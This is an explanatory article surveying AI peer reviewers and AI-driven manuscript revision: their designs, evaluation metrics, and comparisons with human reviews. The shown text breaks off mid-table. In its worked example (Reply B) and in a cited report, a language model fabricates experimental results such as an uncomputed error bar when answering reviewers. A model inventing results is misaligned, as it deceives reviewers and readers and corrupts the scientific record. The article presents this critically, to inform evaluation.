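# AI feedback on research manuscripts: what review and revision by language models improve, and what they leave unchanged

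## What is review-centred communication, and how could one tell whether it works?

In peer review, other experts in the field examine a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. The authors submit a manuscript, and an editor or conference committee sends it to a few reviewers, usually anonymous, who write down its strengths and weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In practice, a review consists of separate criticisms. A criticism of a single aspect of the paper, such as a missing error bar or a muddled introduction, is called a review item. After receiving the reviews, the authors can respond, and the editor or committee decides whether to publish the paper.

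Most research on AI reviewing uses papers from machine learning, where conferences publish much of the work and some, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), review it in public. Authors had to submit papers for ICLR 2027 by 16 September 2026. Reviews appeared on 29 October, and authors could post replies and upload revised papers until 11 November. The conference automatically compares these revisions with the originals. The main text of a revised paper may be ten pages instead of nine, to make room for new results. Reviewers then confer in private, and decisions go out on 9 December.

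The rebuttal is the authors' written answer, and the revision is the changed paper. Under *New this year* (2026), a notice from the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), authors get one page of rebuttal and can update the paper only if the conference accepts it. Authors also don't always make the changes they promise in a rebuttal. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools across the whole research process, cites an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during rebuttal. About a quarter of those commitments never reached the final version, and promised experiments were among the most common omissions.

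A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, and it can follow instructions such as "list the weaknesses of this paper". An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, such as opening files, editing code and running commands, and decides what to do next from the results. A language model without tools can revise a paper's text but not rerun its experiments, while an agent can do both. An AI reviewer is a system built on a language model that reads a manuscript and writes criticism of it, often with a score. The largest deployment of AI reviewers so far was at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

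### Three ways to produce a paper

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation published in May, describes three ways AI systems report research, which it calls draft-centred reporting, review-centred communication and artefact-linked reporting.

In draft-centred reporting, the most common approach, the system works in one direction. It takes whatever the research has produced so far, writes the sections and polishes them into a manuscript. LitLLM, for example, writes related-work sections from papers it has retrieved, and The AI Scientist drafts a complete paper after running its own machine-learning experiments. This is fast, but the prose can be coherent and persuasive even when the evidence is thin.

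In review-centred communication, a person or a system criticises a manuscript, the author (also a person or a system) answers the criticism or changes the text, and an updated manuscript results. If the new version is reviewed and revised again, the process is a revision loop. Two of the survey's examples are a 2023 study of GPT-4's feedback on manuscripts and LLM-REVal, which follows review and revision by language models over several rounds. Review can improve a paper because an objection can force a clarification that the writer might not have thought to add. If the reviser can change the paper's wording and structure but cannot run new experiments or analyses, the result is text-only revision.

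Artefact-linked reporting ties the text to the data, code, logs and result files behind the paper, so a reader can check a number in a table against the run that produced it. Systems that do this are hard to build because text, figures and code all change during a project and have to be kept consistent. The AI Scientist appears in the survey under both this heading and drafting, since it makes its plots and prose in the same process. One system can therefore combine these ways of working. A revision loop in which the critic can open the logs, for example, would be both review-centred and artefact-linked.

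The survey warns that systems for review-centred communication can get better at writing criticism and answering it without making the paper's content any more faithful. It cites no experiment for this, so the claim is a hypothesis, but a plausible one given how AI reviewers are trained. Developers have trained them on large collections of published reviews (OpenReviewer, for instance, on 79,000 of them). Such collections contain many examples of good criticism but much less information about whether the criticised numbers were right. Kong and colleagues similarly distinguish the forms of research, which AI now produces easily, from its substance, by which they mean evidence, judgment, provenance and accountability.

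### Four things a study can measure

Whether review-centred communication works depends on what one measures, and studies of it measure at least four different things. *AutoResearch AI* uses the term "authority borrowing" for the mistake of treating strength on one dimension of quality as strength on the others.

**The quality of the review** is the most studied of the four. In their survey of the field, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that rebuttal and revision have received far less attention than the writing of reviews. Researchers can ask experts or another language model to rate a review. They can also compute its overlap with a human review, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also raises. Overlap is easy to compute, but it gives no credit for a correct criticism that no human made. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) proposes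 planting logical contradictions in conference papers and counting how many the reviewer finds, which gives a right answer to score against.

Ratings have problems too, including a bias towards longer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues report an experiment at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, from an average of 268 words to 755, and showed 458 experienced reviewers either the short or the long version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Language models can easily write long reviews, so this bias probably raises their ratings.

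King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, carefully compared reviews by the model Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 paid human reviews of 124 manuscripts, nearly all written before the manuscripts went to a journal. The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. But King and Worthington state that they did not measure how far later revisions improved the papers.

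One way to judge a review is to ask the paper's authors how satisfied they are with it, since they know the paper best and have to use the feedback. But they also have the most to lose from a negative review. Goldberg and colleagues found that, after controlling for a review's length and quality, authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower on the same seven-point scale than reviews recommending acceptance. Satisfaction is easier to interpret when the review doesn't affect whether the paper is accepted. In the service that supplied King and Worthington's human reviews, reviewers give advice before submission and do not judge whether the paper meets a journal's standard. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about that service, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

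One possible measure is the score of the revised paper, which a revision loop produces anyway because each round ends with a new review. Kong and colleagues describe how their system, ARIS, raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision, running more than 20 experiments and cutting unsupported claims. The score alone doesn't show which of those changes raised it. NeurIPS, in its 2026 guidelines, asks reviewers to judge clarity alongside quality, significance and originality, so a clearer paper deserves a better mark for clarity, and its score can rise even if nothing else about it has changed.

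**Scientific fidelity** is the degree to which a paper's claims match what the researchers did and what the data, code and runs show. To measure it, someone has to compare a claim with the run behind it. Manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer sees the paper but none of the artefacts, can catch a paper that contradicts itself but will usually miss one that is consistent and false. Fidelity is narrower than scientific merit. A paper that accurately reports a small, dull experiment has high fidelity but may not be worth publishing.

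### One question from a reviewer, three replies

In an invented example, a paper proposes a new way to train an image classifier and reports an accuracy of 84.1%, against 82.9% for the existing method used as the baseline. Each figure comes from a single training run. The abstract claims that the new method "outperforms the baseline". A reviewer asks how much the accuracy varies from run to run.

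Training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values and the order of the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes training one image classifier with 10,000 different seeds and changing nothing else. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a spread of 1.82 points, although most runs fell between 89.5% and 90.5%. A gap of 1.2 points between two single runs could therefore be luck. How likely that is depends on the model and data, and the only way to find out is to repeat the runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating runs to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

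Reply A changes "outperforms the baseline" to "reached higher accuracy than the baseline in a single run". This text-only revision helps a little because the sentence now matches the log, but it doesn't show whether the method is better. The reply is still respectable, since NeurIPS, in its 2022 checklist for authors, asked about error bars and accepted "no" with a proper justification, such as the amount of computation they require. Rewording can just as easily make a claim less accurate. Changing it to "delivers a consistent gain" would have looked more responsive to the reviewer but been less true.

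Reply B adds an error bar. The table now reads 84.1 ± 0.3 against 82.9 ± 0.2, with a note that the figures are averages over five seeds, but nobody ran the five seeds. A language model can produce this reply without anyone intending fraud, because a rebuttal to a question about variance normally contains numbers like these. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which presents a system for helping authors answer reviewers, reports that models generating rebuttals directly as text often fabricate experimental results. ICLR's 2026 rules forbid authors to fabricate data, whether or not they use a language model. Comparing the old and new manuscripts would reveal the added "± 0.3" but not whether it was fabricated, because an honest error bar would look the same. The logs would settle this, but ICLR only encourages reviewers to look at supplementary material such as code and does not require it.

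Reply C runs the experiment. The authors train each system five more times with new seeds:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (%) | 83.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Baseline (%) | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The gap between the method and the baseline has shrunk from 1.2 points to 0.2. Individual runs of the same system differ by more than a point, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to +1.0, so the data are consistent with a small improvement, a small loss or no difference. The paper no longer claims that its method outperforms the baseline.

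Five seeds do not capture all of the noise either. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) identify the way researchers split their data into training and test sets as the largest source of variation in such comparisons, and Reply C uses the same split throughout. A fuller test would also vary the split, which would most likely leave the authors even less sure of a difference.

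Review quality is identical in all three cases because the reviewer asked the same question, and it was the right one. A study that measured only review quality would therefore find no difference between the replies. Reply B probably gets the highest score, because it appears to answer the question in full and keeps the headline result. Reply C could score lower than the original paper, because it loses the improvement that justified publication. NeurIPS does accept papers about negative results, but it expects more than an observation that an experiment did not turn out as hoped. The authors who sent Reply C may not feel grateful to the reviewer either. The satisfaction and score entries below are guesses about how people would react, while the other two columns follow from the set-up.

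| | Review quality | Authors' satisfaction | Score of the revised paper | Scientific fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: rewords the claim | Same | Little change | Little change, perhaps up | Up slightly |
| Reply B: invents an error bar | Same | Up, if the paper gets in | Up | Down |
| Reply C: runs five repeats | Same | Perhaps down | Up or down | Up |

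## How does a language model review a manuscript?

A language model can only criticise the material its developers give it. This input, called the context, contains the instructions (the prompt), the manuscript and anything else the system has fetched, and every model has a limit on its length. AI reviewers differ mainly in what they are given to read, which may be the paper's text alone or may include related papers and the authors' code. Some developers also train a general model further on published reviews, while others use one unchanged.

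### One prompt, one pass

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest kind of AI reviewer. Their program extracts the title, abstract, captions and main text from a paper's PDF and adds them to a fixed set of instructions. GPT-4 then writes its feedback in one go, under four headings: significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement. It doesn't check its criticisms against the paper afterwards, and it can't look anything up.

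GPT-4 receives the figure captions but not the images, so it might learn that a figure plots accuracy against training time but not that the curves cross. Its knowledge of other research came from training data that ended in September 2021, and the papers it reviewed were newer. That may be one reason it commented on novelty about a tenth as often as human reviewers did, even though the first heading in its prompt covered novelty.

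### Turning pages into text

Nearly every design starts by converting the paper into text, and a bad conversion can harm every later step. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a system where one agent revises rejected papers, running new experiments where needed, and a separate AI reviewer criticises each version. The reviewer scored 0.575 when a page-recognition model read the finished PDF and wrote out its contents in Markdown, a simple plain-text format. It scored 0.463 when the program Pandoc converted the paper's LaTeX files, the typesetting code behind most machine learning papers.

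These scores are the average of three marks between 0 and 1 that another language model gives each review. The first is for overlap with the human reviews. The second is for faithfulness, where a review gets 1 if the paper contradicts none of its factual claims, 0.5 if it contradicts one, and 0 if it contradicts more. The third is for calibration, meaning that the verdict agrees with the human reviewers and fits the review's own text. Faithfulness fell from 0.500 with page recognition to 0.365 with converted LaTeX, and calibration fell from 0.589 to 0.403. Given the total scores, overlap must have barely changed, from about 0.64 to 0.62. So the reviewer raised much the same issues in both formats but made more false statements about the paper. Vats and colleagues explain that Pandoc broke tables and formulas, and the reviewer then misreported the numbers. Even with page recognition, at least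 half of the reviews contained a claim that the paper contradicted.

A reviewer that sees only the converted text can't tell a conversion error from an author's mistake. *OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) therefore shows authors the converted text and lets them correct it before the review starts.

### A panel of personas

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) presents AI-Paper-Review, a tool that gives authors criticism of a draft before they submit it. It covers computer architecture, which is the design of processors and memory systems. A language model wrote the tool's pool of 200 reviewers by combining ten subfields with twenty personas. A persona is an instruction to act as a particular kind of reviewer, such as one who cares most about fair comparisons. The tool works in four steps.

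1. **Selection.** The program turns the start of the draft, and the keywords of each reviewer, into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the program compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated texts. By default it picks the ten best matches, never using the same persona twice and limiting how many come from one subfield.
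2. **Reviewing.** The ten reviewers work in parallel without seeing each other's comments. Each writes five to ten comments and labels them major, moderate or minor.
3. **Clustering.** The program also computes an embedding for each comment. The first comment opens a cluster, and every other comment with a similarity of at least 0.55 to it joins. The next comment left over opens another cluster, and so on. The most severe comment in each cluster becomes its headline.
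4. **Ranking.** Each cluster gets a score, and the author sees the highest scores first.

The score depends on agreement and severity:

score = *n* × (½ × mean severity + ½ × highest severity)

Here *n* is the number of different personas in the cluster, and a major comment counts 3, a moderate one 2 and a minor one 1. Suppose four personas raise the same issue and label it major, moderate, moderate and minor. The mean severity is 2 and the highest is 3, so the score is 4 × (2 + 3)/2 = 10. A major flaw that only one persona notices scores 3, but a minor point that four personas raise scores 4, so a small complaint can rank above a possibly fatal one. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be among people, because all ten reviewers are the same model with different instructions.

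Wu tried the tool on 20 papers with known human reviews. It reduced an average of 94 comments per paper to 29 clusters. Ranking the clusters helped, as the top ten contained 56% of the human concerns that the tool found, against 28% for ten clusters picked at random. Reviewer selection seems to matter less. The chosen reviewers fitted the papers much better than random ones would have, but their fit had almost no relation to how many human concerns the panel found.

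Increasing the panel from four reviewers to ten raised the share of human concerns it found from 72% to 85%, but also raised the number of comments matching no human concern from 9 to 29 per paper. Wu didn't test a panel without personas, so the gain may come simply from writing more comments.

### Searching the literature

A panel that sees only the manuscript still has to judge from memory whether an idea is new. Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free web service that searches for related work before writing a review. It converts the PDF to Markdown and writes search queries of varying breadth, some for competing methods and benchmarks, others for papers on the same problem or with similar techniques. A search engine runs these queries on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. The reviewer picks the most relevant results by their titles and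 abstracts, then either keeps each abstract or downloads the full paper and writes a longer summary focused on what matters for the comparison. It writes the review from the manuscript and these summaries. Jiang and Ng expect it to work less well in fields where researchers don't post their papers on arXiv.

The prompt for the reviewer in AppliedScientist sets out seven phases: reading the paper, searching the literature, judging novelty, judging impact, criticising the methods, checking how the paper presents its contribution, and suggesting improvements. When Vats and colleagues shuffled the phases and let the reviewer choose how to proceed, it often skipped steps and wrote weaker reviews.

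In the search phase, the reviewer can search an index built from the titles and abstracts of over a million arXiv papers, by meaning as well as by exact words. If it needs details from a paper, it sends a question such as "What are its results on Y?" to a second model, which reads the full paper and returns only the answer, so whole papers don't fill up the reviewer's context. The search leaves out anything published less than three months before the manuscript's submission date. Without that cut-off, the reviewer criticised authors for not citing work that didn't exist when they were writing.

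Before finishing, the reviewer checks that the manuscript or the retrieved papers support its factual statements. Vats and colleagues followed up 14 novelty objections that cited specific earlier work and had survived every round of revision. All 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. In two cases, however, the earlier work was the authors' own preprint of the same project, and the reviewer used it to argue that the submission added little. Vats and colleagues counted these objections as valid, but a preprint is often an earlier version of the same paper.

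This reviewer doesn't examine code, because its prompt assigns that to other reviewers. Vats and colleagues also gave it no memory of earlier drafts, so that old scores wouldn't influence new ones. As a result, it can't detect when a number changes between versions without explanation.

### Opening the files

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all models from late 2025. Each agent got a folder with the manuscript, its figures and any supplementary files and code the authors had supplied. About three quarters of the papers came with code, and one had 8,285 code files. The agents could run commands, write files and search the web, but they could not access the publishers'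 sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

The prompt gives the agent a to-do list. The agent reads the paper and supplementary files, drafts possible criticisms, then reads the code and tries to run it. After searching the literature, it checks that each drafted criticism is correct and important. The final review has at most five items, the most serious first, and can be empty. Each item consists of a claim and, as evidence, exact quotations from the paper, the code or other sources, with a comment on each quotation.

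One item concerned a method for simulating molecules. The method repeatedly solves an equation containing a matrix, and the solution can fail if the matrix is close to singular, which roughly means that some of its rows are nearly redundant. GPT-5.2 or one of the other models could have raised this concern from the manuscript alone. But this agent also quoted the line of code that passes the matrix to a standard routine without checking it, and it quoted the routine's documentation, which warns of errors in such cases. It reported that running the code on a singular matrix produced an error.

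Quotations make a criticism easy to check, but they can't show that something is missing from a paper. For a paper on air pollution, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a sentence about the pollution estimates and objected that the authors hadn't corrected a known bias in them. The authors had corrected it in an equation elsewhere in the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the limit on context. When a session gets too long, the software replaces its earlier parts with a summary that leaves out details. Of the 260 comments in which the scientists described a weakness of the AI reviewers, 37 were about this kind of mistake.

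Newer systems also record how they reached their criticisms. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), ProReviewer logs the claims, questions and observations that guide its reading, and DeepReviewer 2.0 links each claim to evidence and suggested fixes.

### Checking by calculation

Some criticisms don't need a language model's judgment. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) presents Skepthical, an AI reviewer with four specialised parts. The first uses language models to look for general problems. The second extracts the main mathematical statements and tests them with computer algebra, or checks that the units on both sides of an equation match. The third writes and runs short programs to check that the paper's numbers are consistent with one another. The fourth downloads the cited papers and checks that they support what the manuscript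 attributes to them.

To find out which parts of a reviewing system's design matter, Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. On astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 53% with 978 lines of instructions. It found 61% when it could also run code and fetch papers, though the uncertainty ranges for 53% and 61% overlap. Skepthical found 71%. GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either prompt and no tools, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the instructions and tools. Requiring the system to read cited papers helped on astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 47% of the planted citation errors and no other system caught more than 27%. The requirement made no clear difference on machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature well.

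The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the reviewer can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (Liang and colleagues) | The paper's text and captions | Figures, recent literature, code |
| Panel of personas (Wu) | The manuscript, with figures for some models | Literature the model doesn't already know, code |
| Literature search (Jiang and Ng; Vats and colleagues) | The manuscript and related arXiv papers | Work missing from arXiv, code, earlier drafts |
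| Calculation (Zubeldia and colleagues) | The manuscript, cited papers, results of its own checks | The authors' code, data and logs |
| Agent with files (Kim and colleagues) | The manuscript, supplementary files, submitted code, the web | Anything the authors didn't submit, runs too expensive to repeat |

Of these reviewers, only an agent with access to the files could catch the invented "± 0.3" in the classifier paper, because the code might show that the training script runs only once, with a fixed seed.

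### Learning from past reviews

Idahl and Ahmadi made OpenReviewer by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which means they continued its training on examples of one task, in this case writing a review of a given paper. They started with 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS since 2022, and kept 79,000, mainly by dropping reviews whose writers had been less confident. They used the earliest available version of each paper, because a later one might already have fixed what the reviewers complained about. They also removed the appendices, so the model never learned to check them.

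Published reviews contain reviewers' conclusions but little of the reasoning that led to them. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models to reconstruct that reasoning for 13,378 ICLR submissions, in three stages. In the novelty stage, a model generates three questions about the paper, and a search finds about 60 related papers and keeps the best ten. In the next stage, a model combines the human reviews with the authors' rebuttals and uses details from the rebuttals to turn criticisms into concrete suggestions. In the last stage, a model looks for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigns a confidence level. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepReviewer, a model with 14 billion parameters, to work through these stages before giving its verdict. Users can skip the novelty search, or all three stages, to save time.

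*CycleResearcher* (2024) trained a model called CycleReviewer on published reviews to score papers, then used those scores as the reward for training another model to write papers.

Fine-tuning on reviews doesn't guarantee that a model can find errors. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, OpenReviewer and another small fine-tuned model found fewer than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine-learning papers. Both are much smaller than the leading general models, so the test doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of size.

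### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get a score is to have the model write a number at the end of its review. General models used to score papers too high. Idahl and Ahmadi found that GPT-4o gave 400 conference papers an average of 7.7 out of 10, while human reviewers and OpenReviewer both averaged 5.4. OpenReviewer's score for a paper was typically 0.96 points away from that paper's average human score. A program that answered 5.4 every time would also have been off by about one point, because the human scores had a standard deviation of only 1.2.

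A better test is how closely the model's ranking of papers matches people's ranking. Spearman correlation measures this, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DeepReviewer reached 0.40 on submissions to ICLR 2025.

The Stanford reviewer marks a paper on seven qualities: originality, importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity of writing, value to other researchers, and how well the paper is related to earlier work. Its overall score is a weighted combination of these marks. Jiang and Ng used linear regression to find the weights that best matched human scores on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On 147 other submissions, the overall score had a correlation of 0.42 with a single human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. The weights reflect the preferences of ICLR reviewers, so the website only displays a score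 if the author is aiming for ICLR.

Vats and colleagues report higher correlations, 0.57 for their own reviewer and 0.51 for Stanford's. They compared the scores with the average score from several human reviewers, which is less noisy than one reviewer's score, so these figures are not directly comparable with 0.42.

A paper can score higher in the Stanford formula through clarity alone, as it can under the NeurIPS guidelines, unless the formula gives clarity a zero or negative weight. The marks for sound experiments and well-supported claims also depend on the text, since the Stanford reviewer has no access to the experiments themselves.

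## Are the criticisms correct, important and different from those of human reviewers?

Early tests of AI reviewers compared their criticisms with human ones. In the first large test, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Liang and colleagues ran their single-prompt GPT-4 reviewer on 3,096 papers from 15 Nature group journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions.

### Counting shared points

Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to do the matching. It listed the separate criticisms in its own feedback and in each human review, paired those that made the same point, and rated the similarity of each pair on a scale from 5 to 10. GPT-4 paired comments too readily, so the researchers kept only pairs with a rating of 7 or higher. They then computed a hit rate:

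hit rate = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The hit rate is |A ∩ B| / |A|, where A is the set of GPT-4's criticisms of a paper, B is the set from one human reviewer, and A ∩ B contains the criticisms in A that have a match in B. If GPT-4 makes six criticisms and the human makes two of the same ones, the hit rate is 2/6, or 33%. To measure how often two people agree, the researchers replaced GPT-4's criticisms with those of another human reviewer. They used only as many as GPT-4 had written for that paper, starting from the first, so that long human reviews would not distort the comparison.

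To test whether GPT-4 was writing generic criticisms that fit any paper, the researchers compared each human review with GPT-4's review of a different paper from the same journal and broad field, or from the same year of ICLR.

| | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans | GPT-4 on a different paper and one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 30.85% | 28.58% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% | 3.91% |

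Shuffling reduced the hit rate to almost zero, so GPT-4 was responding to the individual papers. The remaining rate was nine times as high at ICLR as at the Nature journals, perhaps because a request such as "compare with more baselines" applies to most machine-learning papers.

Three of the researchers checked GPT-4's matching by hand on 12,035 pairs of comments. About 78% of its matches were right, and it found 88% of the true ones. Four annotators also compared the reviews of 400 Nature papers without GPT-4's help and got similar hit rates, 28% for GPT-4 and 25% for a second human reviewer.

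GPT-4 was more likely to raise a criticism if several human reviewers had made it. For papers at the Nature journals, it raised 11% of the criticisms that only one reviewer had made and 32% of those that three or more had made. Its hit rate was also higher for papers that ICLR rejected (47%) than for the top 5% of accepted papers (31%). Human reviewers also agreed with one another more about rejected papers, so these papers probably had more obvious flaws.

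Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers, mostly in the United States, who had each received GPT-4's feedback on a paper of their own. Of these, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more helpful than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. But about half of that second group (41.9% of all respondents) also rated it less helpful than many human reviewers' feedback. Another 17.5% rated it much less helpful than most human feedback. About two thirds thought it was less specific than many or most human reviews. One participant wrote that the reasons it gave were "too vague and not domain specific", and another said it lacked deep criticism of the design of the model in their paper. Even so, 65.3% thought it offered, at least to some extent, points that human reviewers had overlooked.

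Liang and colleagues note that they tested one model with one prompt, on papers from leading English-language venues, and that their survey volunteers were probably more interested in AI than most researchers. They regard their results as a lower bound on what language models could do.

GPT-4 also read only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper. The average Nature paper had 12,444, so GPT-4 typically saw about half of it. Its comments still matched a human reviewer's as often as a second human's did, which is a reason to doubt how well matching measures the quality of a review.

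### Why agreement does not show that a criticism is right

Whether a criticism matches a human reviewer's is an imperfect test of whether it is correct. Two reviewers can make the same false criticism because both overlooked the same equation in an appendix. A correct criticism can also go unmatched, since human reviewers often raise different points. At the Nature journals, fewer than a third of one human reviewer's criticisms matched those of another.

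Overlap also counts easy and difficult criticisms equally, so a reviewer that made only the most common requests could reach a respectable hit rate. GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as human reviewers did, while humans asked nearly seven times as often for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes). A reviewer can ask for another dataset without understanding the method, but a useful request for an ablation depends on knowing which part might contribute nothing.

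Liang and colleagues suggested planting errors in papers as a future test, and others have since done so. But planted errors can't show whether a reviewer's other criticisms are sound. Someone who knows the field has to read the paper and judge each one.

### Rating criticisms one at a time

Kim and colleagues did this for the 82 papers that their AI reviewers had examined with access to the code and supplementary files. The raters were 45 scientists from 25 institutions, about half of them faculty, and each judged papers from their own subfield. Together they spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items. The human items came from the first-round reports that the journals had published, with at most three reviewers per paper. The AI reviewers read the manuscript from before review, so both sides criticised the same version.

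The scientists rated each item in three steps and went on to the next step only if the item passed:

1. **Correctness.** Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If there was any slight doubt, the scientist had to choose "not correct".
2. **Significance.** A correct item scores 2 if it is insightful and would help to improve the paper. It scores 1 if it is worth keeping but minor, such as a typo, and 0 if the review would be better without it.
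3. **Evidence.** If the item scored at least 1, do the quotations or reasoning that come with it support it well enough?

An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 and has sufficient evidence. After rating the items, the scientist also picked the best and the worst human review of the paper. The comparison labels the people who wrote them the top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers, so these labels refer to different people from paper to paper.

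| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive items than the top-rated human reviewer (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models did better than the lowest-rated one. Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' items were incorrect, about twice the top-rated human's 8%, but the models matched or exceeded that reviewer overall because their correct items were more often important.

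King and Worthington found the opposite pattern for errors, but they used a later model and compared it with paid reviewers rather than with the best of two or three journal referees. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The share of fully positive items also favours short reviews. The AI reviewers were limited to five items and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and one had 72. A human who adds small corrections to three serious objections lowers their percentage without making the review worse. Over the whole study, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author with time to read everything would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the best human.

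When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models in just under a third. This result is less favorable to GPT-5.2 than its lead in the table, and it may be closer to how an editor would see the reviews.

The ratings are uncertain. On 27 papers a second scientist rated the same 908 items, and the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time. Agreement that high is easy to reach when most items are correct. Both scientists accepted 743 items, both rejected only about 36, and they disagreed about roughly 129. So when at least one of them thought a criticism was wrong, both did about one time in five. They gave the same significance rating to 60% of items. Averages over hundreds of items can still be informative, but only if the scientists were equally strict with AI and human reviewers. They could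 probably tell which items came from AI, because those all had the same layout of claim, quotation and comment.

### New points and repeated points

Kim and colleagues compared items in pairs to find out whether AI reviewers raise different points from people. They counted two items as similar if both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer objects that a figure has no error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, the items are not similar, because they criticise the same figure for different reasons.

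There were 65,704 pairs, so GPT-5.4 did the comparing. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones (its specificity). An error rate of 3.2% on dissimilar pairs matters a great deal when hardly any pairs are really similar, so the researchers applied a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

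With these values, an observed rate of 6% falls to about 3.3%. The low rates below therefore depend heavily on an error rate measured on only 164 examples.

After correction, 74% of the AI items had a similar item in at least one human review of the same paper. The other 26% (confidence interval 16% to 35%) raised issues that none of the human reviewers had raised. These new items were nearly as likely to be correct as the rest (81.8% against 84.4%), and their evidence was just as good. A smaller share of the correct new items got the top mark for significance (57.6% against 63.5%). Overall, 48.1% of the new items were fully positive.

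A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's items, about the same as another human reviewer (25.8%). These figures are close to the hit rates that Liang and colleagues measured for GPT-4, although models improved greatly between the two measurements. An AI's agreement with one human reviewer seems to be limited mainly by how little human reviewers agree with each other.

Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that a human had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human criticisms. Authors whose three human reviewers were replaced by AI would therefore miss about half of the specific objections.

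The AI reviewers repeated one another much more than people did. About 21% of the item pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, against 3% for two humans and 5% for a human and an AI. Part of this gap arises because the human reviews were twice as long. Two reviews of four items each make 16 pairs and two of nine items make 81, so one shared point raises the percentage about five times as much between the short reviews. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the averages imply roughly three or four similar pairs per paper between two AI reviewers and two or three between two humans. The three models came from different companies but had the same prompt and tools, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether varying these would produce more varied reviews.

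Replacing one human on a review panel with an AI reviewer hardly changes the variety of criticism, but a panel made up only of AI reviewers would lose much of it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) suggests that real panels are already becoming more uniform. It used a language model to extract and match the claims in reviews from ICLR and journals, and found that overlap between reviews had risen. Overlap also rose among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so the flagged reviews explain only part of the increase. Some unflagged reviews may still have had help from AI, so this doesn't show that people have independently started to think alike.

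### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 types, and five types accounted for 189 of them:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know what the field treats as normal | 54 |
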